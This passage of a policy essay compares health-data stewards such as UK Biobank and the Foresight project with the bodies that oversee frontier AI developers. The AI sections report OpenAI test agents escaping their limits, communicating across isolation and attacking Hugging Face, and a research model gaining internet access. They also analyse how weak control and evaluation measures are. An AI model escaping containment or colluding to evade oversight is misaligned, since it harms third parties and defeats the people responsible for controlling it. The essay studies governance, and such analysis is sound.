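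Support therefore depends heavily on the conditions. In the Salus cooperative's survey, too, fewer people were willing to donate data if the results would stay closed. A steward that asks people whether they support "health research" will get a high figure but learn little about their support for a project with a commercial partner and unpublished results.

The kind of record also matters to public support. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* gives reasons to doubt that broad support for reusing health data extends to family doctors' files. These files may contain decades of private conversations and describe several generations of a family.

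Surveys also can't settle what a steward owes the minority. Sidewalk Labs' project had majority support in Toronto, but that did not answer its opponents' objections. An opt-out addresses such objections better than majority support does, if people know about it and it covers the data they care about.

### Foresight

Foresight is a generative AI model trained on the sequences of events in many patients' medical records, such as a vaccination, followed by a hospital stay for pneumonia and then a new heart drug. It estimates which events are likely to come next for a patient, such as a heart attack, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

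Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the Foresight AI model on records of about 57 million people in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers wanted nearly everyone's records because smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* expresses the hope that such a model could find opportunities to treat people earlier and save lives.

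The controls were much tighter than UK Biobank's. The researchers worked on NHS England's secure platform, and the trained model had to stay there with the data. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the records or the model. NHS staff had to check any result before it left the platform. The British Heart Foundation, a charity whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, stresses that members of the public helped to approve and shape the research.

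In June 2025, soon after publicity about the model, a joint committee of the BMA and the RCGP objected. It had not known that an AI model was being trained on records that family doctors had supplied for COVID-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and to refer itself to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, said that family doctors took their legal responsibility for patients' records seriously and wanted to be sure that the data was not being used "beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)).

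NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the Foresight project. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England replied that the researchers had a data sharing agreement and that an advisory group of family doctors had reviewed it. In a complaint to the regulator, medConfidential (2025) pointed out that the public register of data uses had only one line on the matter, dating from 2020, and that Foresight began in 2023. Both accounts can be true, because the advisory group may have reviewed a general agreement on COVID-19 research without considering this model.

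The dispute was therefore mostly about purpose. NHS England and the British Heart Foundation describe Foresight as COVID-19 research, but the lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, told The Independent that the team was also testing whether the model could predict the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. This can be defended, because the pandemic affected people with many different illnesses and researchers learn how good a model is by testing it widely. Still, a family doctor who handed over records in an emergency would have been surprised by the range of conditions tested.

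The project remains paused. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the regulator found NHS England legally responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, which hosts the data science centre. The regulator has released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). In an August 2026 preprint, the researchers said they had trained several versions of the model and measured their performance, but had not asked to take any results off the platform before the pause.

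medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what evidence the enthusiastic press release of 2025 could have rested on. That is a fair question, since the press release came first and the pause cannot explain the missing results. The group also objects that the team has never put Foresight to NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data. Eight other projects from the same centre did go to the advisory group after the controversy, and most needed improvements, according to medConfidential. The campaigners are fierce opponents of the institute, but they quote the advisory group's minutes at length.

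The doctors' objections do not prove that patients objected. Nobody elected the BMA or the college to speak for patients, and family doctors have their own interest, because they may be liable if someone misuses the records. The college's response to another project suggests that it cares about both consent and liability. In February 2026 the health secretary ordered NHS England to collect family doctors' records for studies whose participants had consented, such as UK Biobank. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) shows that the order rests partly on the same 2012 act as care.data. This time the college was supportive, telling Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that it had long promoted sharing records where patients had given specific consent. It also noted that the order relieved doctors of liability.

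Others were less happy, because the records had been collected only for the pandemic. According to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025), doctors' representatives feared that reusing them without asking patients would damage trust. The government answered that it would share data only about people who had explicitly consented. That is a strong answer for UK Biobank's volunteers, but it does not quite address the complaint that officials changed a promise after people had relied on it.

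### Who left UK Biobank

Leaving takes some effort, so exit can show things about public support that a survey cannot, but only if people can really leave. Foresight's training data excluded the family doctor records of patients who had refused to share them, but according to ZME Science this opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. And no one can remove a single person's record from a model already trained on it.

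UK Biobank's volunteers can leave at any time without giving a reason. By 22 May 2026, a month after the public learned of the data sale, 276 of the about 425,000 volunteers it could contact had asked to withdraw, or roughly one in 1,500. Of those who asked, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds and 109 had not decided. Most of the 158 chose the strongest option, which ends all further use of their data and samples. Earlier press stories about insurance companies had led to 31 confirmed withdrawals, and stories about researchers in China had led to 166.

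UK Biobank's Oversight Committee called the number of withdrawals low. It is a tiny share of the volunteers, but it is high compared with an ordinary month. About 2,000 people have fully withdrawn since recruitment, which ended in 2010, an average of about ten a month.

The volunteers may still trust UK Biobank. They joined to help medical research, and the sale may not have changed their minds about its value. UK Biobank received 1,716 calls and emails about the incident by 22 May, and most of the people who called or wrote did not ask to leave.

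Volunteers may also have stayed out of inertia, since an email from a charity is easy to ignore and leaving takes several steps. If staff could not tell whether a volunteer who asked to leave had seen UK Biobank's account of the incident, they sent it and waited for the volunteer to confirm the request. By 22 May, two thirds of those who had asked by email had confirmed, compared with only 12 of the 59 who had phoned. Many callers may have had less time to confirm, because people without a known email address were the last to hear from UK Biobank.

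Inertia alone does not convincingly explain why so few volunteers have left UK Biobank, because the million people who opted out in 2021 had to make an effort too. They were about one in fifty of the patients concerned, roughly thirty times UK Biobank's withdrawal rate. But those patients had never volunteered for anything, and they could still stop their records from leaving the surgery. A UK Biobank volunteer who withdraws cannot get back a copy of their data that someone has already taken, so even an angry volunteer might see little point in leaving. The low withdrawal rate is good evidence that few volunteers wanted to punish UK Biobank, but much weaker evidence that the rest approve of how it is run. The number who still fill in questionnaires and come back for repeat scans would be more informative.

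The volunteers who contacted UK Biobank were angriest about how they had found out. The Oversight Committee concluded that timing was the main cause of dissatisfaction, and that people who heard from the media first suffered a "trust shock". UK Biobank had agreed with ministers not to tell volunteers before the statement in Parliament on 23 April. It put a notice on its website that day, but sent emails only from 28 April and letters from 1 to 7 May. It staggered the emails to keep them out of spam folders and to help its contact centre cope with the replies. According to the committee, the tone improved once people had heard from UK Biobank directly. This evidence comes only from people who got in touch, but it fits the care.data case, in which the public also learned of the scheme mainly from its critics.

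Organisations that withdraw their data have much more effect than individuals who do. In 2026, during a dispute over family doctors' contracts, the BMA's *GPs in England say progress made but Government offer is insufficient* recommended that practices take collective action over their data sharing agreements, and mentioned the UK Biobank breach. One practice can withhold thousands of records at once. But the doctors would be using this power partly to get a better contract, and their patients would not have chosen to withhold the records. The government may also take the power away. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026), a minister confirmed plans to move decisions about access to NHS data to national and regional bodies, through legislation if necessary.

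### Oversight after approval

Consent when people join and the right to leave do little to govern how their data are used in between. In September 2026 Inoue used the UK Biobank sale to argue that stewards should add continuous oversight to their checks on applicants. A steward would monitor data throughout their life, focusing on the riskiest uses. It would connect technical measures, such as logs of who opened which file, to an institution accountable for what the logs show. It would also report to the public and be able to respond to concerns after granting access.

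Under continuous oversight, training Foresight, a general AI model, in 2023 would have prompted a new review, even if the 2020 agreement allowed it. Reviewers could then have asked whether predicting 1,000 conditions was still COVID-19 research, and family doctors would have heard about the model before journalists did. The Advisory Group for Data moved in this direction when it considered the centre's eight other projects, advising NHS England to review any future amendments carefully to ensure that they stayed within the pandemic rules.

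The PHG Foundation urges the Health Data Research Service, a new British service with £600 million in promised funding, to keep its rules under review as technology changes and to explain how it will audit AI models trained on its secure platforms. Keeping the data secure isn't enough if a model can memorise parts of patients' records and reveal them later.

The obvious objection is cost. UK Biobank automated its file checks because manual checks would need so many people, and reviewing whole projects would need more skilled staff. Inoue argues that oversight should be proportionate, which is sensible, but someone must still decide which projects are risky. Frequent reviews can also become a formality, especially if reviewers depend on the researchers for information.

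Continuous oversight also does not give patients a say. A committee of experts could follow Foresight for years and approve every step without most of the 57 million people in its data ever hearing of it. Publishing the committee's decisions would at least let them find out and object. The steward would then need the power to act on their objections. NHS England could halt Foresight within days because the records and the trained model were both on its own platform.

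## What overseers of frontier AI developers can enforce

No overseer of a frontier AI developer has the kind of custody that let NHS England halt Foresight. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their model weights on computers they own or rent, so anyone who wants to check either company has to rely on a vote, a contract or a law.

What overseers can enforce became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped the test's limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Within four months, both companies had agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, and California had sued OpenAI. For each overseer, it helps to know who appoints and pays it, what it may see and publish, what it can stop, and who could go to court if the developer ignored it.

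### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust owns a special class of shares that are worth almost nothing as an investment but carry votes for directors. Under the original plan, the trust would elect one director at first and a majority later. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who are barred from having a financial interest in the company, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

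The trustees cannot block the release of a model themselves. If they believed that Anthropic was about to release one that could help people make biological weapons, they could replace the directors they elect, and the new directors could overrule the chief executive. That might take too long if the release was a week away. The trustees would also have to learn of the danger, and most of what they know about Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic.

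Shareholders can also get around Anthropic's trust. The 2023 plan let a large enough supermajority of them change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic justified this by saying the design was an experiment. That is reasonable, since trustees who pick their own successors could do the job badly for decades. But the trust is supposed to resist shareholders when profit and safety conflict, and a supermajority is most likely to form when a lot of money is at stake.

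Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) examines in detail Anthropic's *Form S-1* of 26 October 2026, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left. He adds that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If this reading is right, the trust will have the least power while the people who designed it are in charge.

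Listing Anthropic on a stock exchange would also let many more people sue it over its public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they need 2% of the shares in an unlisted company but only $2 million worth in a listed one. Most of the people who could then sue, though, would have bought the shares to make money.

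The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could take the trustees to court, and the public cannot enforce the trust agreement. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who described the design in 2023, wrote that Anthropic itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce it.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to block the change, but they allowed it in return for commitments.

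OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can also require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

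On paper, this is the strongest internal check at either company, because the committee can stop a release directly instead of replacing directors and hoping the new ones will. But its members are not fully separate from the company. The undertakings require only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. The others may sit on both boards, so they could supervise decisions they had voted for. The foundation's wealth is also mostly its stake in the company, which would lose value if OpenAI lost customers because a model was halted.

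The committee meets in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has ever used its power against management's wishes. But the undertakings give two attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, a reason to ask. Either could take the foundation to court if it let the committee become ineffective. No public official has a comparable agreement about Anthropic's trust.

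### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous frontier models are. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started. Anthropic's reason was that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can let someone else look and report.

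Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on removing information in certain categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, lists customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

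Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks. METR has similar access to information but lacks the examiners' power. A bank cannot send its examiners home, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice, whereas METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

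METR is more financially independent, because it takes no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. But Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced this arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

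METR's first large assessment at Anthropic tested both the access and the limits on publishing. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a company whose models improve their successors may move faster than anyone can check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and included about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

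Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's work had begun before the October announcement, and Anthropic's right to redact was broader than the one it described there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day in November, explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any conclusion depended on it.

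METR still published things that Anthropic had reason to dislike. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of one document. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97. This is hard to reconcile with the view that METR is simply captured, but readers who can't see the evidence have to take its judgement on trust.

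Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that Anthropic could share the report with a parliamentary committee without revealing it to competitors.

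Byrne has the stronger case in that argument, although Anthropic could reasonably worry about how well a committee of politicians would keep a technical secret. But he has little power to make the company comply. A Commons committee can formally demand papers, but the House has no practical way to punish a refusal, and a company based in San Francisco can keep its papers there.

Publishing the missing data would not settle everything either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies seldom make claims precise enough to be proved false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator often has only an informed opinion, which a company can reject more easily than a financial auditor's finding that it broke a rule.

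### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit, investigates how models behave. Goodfire, a company, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

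Outside assessors at OpenAI have much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and with selected internal tests. They may read the models' raw chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and will set its own priorities within the access it gets.

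None of the four can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx as objecting that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships.

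Rules on conversations matter because staff know things that no document records. Suppose an engineer tells one of Apollo's assessors in the canteen that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI has not approved that engineer in advance, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the conversation continues. Apollo may then publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitoring records. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Under these rules, an engineer who feared for their job would probably not mention the problem at all.

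Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish anything about models that only OpenAI uses. This is a serious gap because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, since the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI also screens the Transluce staff who take part for security and conflicts of interest, and must approve them.

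These terms are still better than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its earlier contracts, which required written approval before an assessor published anything and kept the contract's terms confidential. An assessor under that contract could not freely explain what it had been unable to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the pilot's conditions publicly as essential, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

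Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can also take complaints about access there. METR's terms at Anthropic do not seem to include a similar route. The committee can require changes but depends heavily on OpenAI for information, which Transluce's findings could supplement. Transluce cannot require changes itself, so the arrangement works only as long as the committee is willing to act.

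Transluce takes no money from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks makes the work look like a contract job. The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

The four organisations' rights come from agreements with OpenAI, so only they could sue over a breach. A non-profit that needs OpenAI's models for its work would think hard before suing. Its practical remedy is to leave and explain why.

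### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it and appoints its head. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and publishes results. No statute gives it the right to see a model or delay its release, so it can examine only what companies agree to show it.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Neither the institute nor the minister could compel it to. Relations seem to have survived, and in December White wrote of looking forward to further work with the institute. That month a minister told MPs that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before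 deployment. This can be true despite Anthropic's refusal, because the institute tests most models by invitation.

In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the same minister was asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. He addressed neither directly. The proposals imply that the US government does not already have this power.

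Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. ARIA does not oversee Anthropic, so this was not a case of a developer capturing its overseer, but it shows that governments and developers recruit from the same small group of people.

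### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the state can learn about a model before the public does. The act protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

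Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, through penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.001% of that. A developer may care more about the publicity. The act does not let the state block a release or a training run. A company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to admit any. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must justify the removal and keep the full version for five years.

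Different bodies hold the information and the power to act on it. METR could compare Anthropic's private risk report with the public one but cannot sue over a misleading statement. The attorney general can sue but does not routinely receive the private version.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also has no power to stop a model.

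The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can challenge them before the EU's Court of Justice.

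These are the strongest powers any public body has over frontier developers, and the Commission can use them without any company's permission. But they are tied to the European market. The act largely exempts research and development on a model before it goes on sale, and a company could avoid a withdrawal order by not offering the model in Europe. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how the Commission will use them against an American company that has the White House's support.

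### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on the same day.

A court has powers that METR and the AI Security Institute lack. It can order a company to produce internal documents, hear witnesses under oath and, if it finds for the state, order the company to change its practices or face penalties for contempt. Published evaluations could also matter more in court, because OpenAI, which can otherwise ignore a critical report, would have to respond once the state's lawyers put it before a judge. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (METR, August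 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

The attack happened in July and the state sued in November, but a trial could be years away. The state also has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen what its agents did, and OpenAI can answer that their behaviour was new. A judge could order interim measures, but judges are usually reluctant to do this when technical facts are in dispute. The suit may therefore affect the next company's precautions more than OpenAI's.

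### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its second interruption in two months, following a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (Axios, August 2026). According to "Managing frontier AI risk" (OpenAI, November 2026), frontier training has since run without a live internet connection, and a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

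OpenAI itself decided to stop and when to start again. Nothing public suggests that a regulator or a court ordered either. Anthropic also chose on its own to hold back its next model, the decision the British MP asked about.

Few outsiders could have required the pause. The embedded assessors had not yet signed their agreements with OpenAI, and those agreements don't let them stop a run. California could have demanded a report of the incident if it met the act's definition, but would then have had to persuade a judge to intervene. The European Commission's powers did not clearly cover a research model that was not for sale, and Britain's institute could have offered advice.

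The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the only body outside management that might have insisted on a pause in training. The undertakings mention halting releases, and this model was not being released, but the committee can also require safety measures during development, and a pause seems to qualify. The committee would have had to learn of the incident quickly, though, and if OpenAI's executives had wanted to continue training, they would have been best placed to delay telling it.

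The pause is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because stopping the largest training runs for twelve days is expensive and nobody ordered the company to do it. Politicians, journalists and evaluators were watching at the time, so outside scrutiny may have helped. But a company's willingness to stop depends on what it expects to lose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that slowing the frontier has to happen across the industry, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Two companies that believe this could keep going even if both thought a longer pause was wise.

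The halt system matters for the same reason. Because staff can stop a training run in 35 seconds, a regulator could, in principle, order them to stop it equally fast. For now, only people inside OpenAI can give that order.

| Overseer | Who appoints and pays it | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can stop | Who can enforce its rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose successors; no financial stake allowed | Mostly what Anthropic tells it | No public reporting duty | Nothing directly; elects directors, but founders and employees can overrule it | Anthropic and large, long-standing shareholders |
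| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Foundation's board; wealth mostly OpenAI shares | Safety practices, and Transluce's full findings | Its own choice | Releases; probably training, as a safety measure | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it but does not pay it | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, minus certain categories of information | Nothing | METR, under its agreement |
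| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI selects them; Transluce takes no fee | Agreed models, tests and records | Findings after redaction; Transluce nothing on internal-only models | Nothing | Each assessor, under its agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | What developers agree to show | Its test results | Nothing | Nobody, since access is voluntary |
| California | State government | Incident reports and risk summaries; more through a lawsuit | Court filings and public summaries | Nothing without a court order | Attorney general |
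| New York, from January 2027 | State government | Incident reports and safety frameworks | Public reports | Nothing without a court order | Attorney general |
| European Commission's AI Office | EU institutions | Documents, models and source code on demand | Its decisions, minus trade secrets | Sale of a model in the EU | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |

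## Which lessons carry over from data to AI models

The record of the data stewards suggests a prediction about the bodies that oversee frontier AI developers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data stewards controlled how others used their data only when they could cut a user off themselves, or when a legal authority would do it for them.
2. Most overseers of AI developers can do neither.
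3. Overseeing an AI model is enough like looking after a dataset for the same rule to hold.
4. So most overseers will have little control over a developer that resists them.

The conclusion applies only to developers that resist oversight. Even a weak arrangement can work well with a company that welcomes it, and the data cases cannot show how often AI companies will resist.

### Whether stewards needed the power to cut users off

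A single steward that controlled unwilling users without either power would disprove the claim about stewards. UK Biobank supports the claim, and it is close to a natural experiment because it has tried two methods of controlling the same data. Closing its platform stopped every analysis there at once, but under its contracts, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted the data they had downloaded.

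Contracts did work when users were willing to comply. In Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a former project leader describes using exercise tests from about 100,000 volunteers to develop software that detects an irregular heartbeat. The team deleted the data when its paper came out in 2020, although UK Biobank had no means of making the team do so.

OpenStreetMap shows that a steward can get wide compliance without control as long as the rules are easy to follow. Its foundation cannot take the map back and can hardly afford to sue, yet many large companies follow its licence. Complying takes them little effort, since a credit fills only one corner of a screen, and they want volunteers to keep updating the map. But the foundation had no effective response when the bottle maker Dopper ignored its letters.

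OpenAI's September pause doesn't fit that explanation well, because it was expensive and voluntary. But OpenAI decided how long the pause lasted, so it shows little about what the company would do if an overseer wanted one that lasted three months.

Waterfront Toronto is a better counterexample because it made Sidewalk Labs drop the Urban Data Trust without having custody of the data or a court order. Like NHS England in its dealings with UK Biobank, it had something the other side still wanted. Stewards could also go through intermediaries such as Alibaba and Google.

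Custody and legal rights were also not enough on their own. UK Biobank had custody in April 2026 but no output check, and it learned of the sale only from a tip-off. European law supported the OpenStreetMap Foundation against Dopper, but the foundation had almost no money for lawyers. The first premise should therefore say that a steward can control an unwilling user if it finds out about a breach in time and can then withhold something the user needs, or get someone else to withhold it.

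### Who can withhold something from an AI developer

Only the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and the European Commission meet even part of this standard. The other overseers cannot stop anything by themselves, so it is true that most overseers lack the power.

Other organisations do have things that developers need, most obviously the companies that rent out computing power, though overseeing AI is not their job. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of current approaches to AI safety, points out that the computing power for frontier training can be detected and denied to a user, which is much harder to do with data. A cloud company could switch off a developer's rented machines as easily as Alibaba took down a listing. But it would need a reason to turn away a very large customer, and it might not know what the machines were doing. A developer that owns its data centres would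 be harder to cut off.

Governments could also give AI overseers the power they lack more easily than they could have given it to UK Biobank's overseers, because UK Biobank's data had gone to institutions around the world. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can reach frontier developers without a large expansion of the state, because so few companies build these systems. Most overseers are thus weak partly by political choice, and a new law could strengthen them.

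### How an AI model differs from a dataset

Researchers who want UK Biobank's data must apply and wait for approval. After the April closure, nobody could use the platform while officials considered whether to reopen it. An AI developer, by contrast, already has its model, and the overseer has to ask to see it. If the overseer takes three weeks to read the test results, training usually continues in the meantime. Delay therefore works against the overseer, which is a reason to expect AI overseers to have less control than data stewards had.

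The comparison arguably casts the wrong party as the steward. An AI developer holds a valuable asset and decides who may use it, as UK Biobank does, so its overseers resemble the bodies that were supposed to keep UK Biobank honest. But comparing them this way leads to much the same result. UK Biobank changed course quickly for ministers and for NHS England, which had money and records that it needed, while campaigners who could only publish criticism waited much longer for changes.

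How a company releases its model matters even more than who holds it at the start. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, just as anyone can copy a downloaded dataset. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the developer's usage policy at that point as "a document, not a control", and adds that volunteers can strip out a model's safety training in an afternoon. The developer usually can't see what people do with the model. The OpenStreetMap Foundation is in a better position, because maps that omit its credit are at least public.

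A model that stays on the developer's servers is more like data on UK Biobank's platform. The developer can withdraw it from every customer at once or block a single account. Garrido-Merchán treats granting or withholding access to weights as a way of governing, on a par with licences and rules. A regulator's order to withdraw a hosted model could therefore work at any time, but an order about open weights has to come before their release.

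UK Biobank can also contact its volunteers, and each can leave. No one has a list of the people who might suffer if someone used an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, and those people have nothing to withdraw. A court cannot easily treat all of humanity as a trust's beneficiaries, which is one reason Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead. Only governments claim to act for people in general, and each does so only for its own population. The difference between data and AI models here is one of degree, because data stewards also affect outsiders, such as volunteers' relatives and people whom insurers sort into new risk groups.

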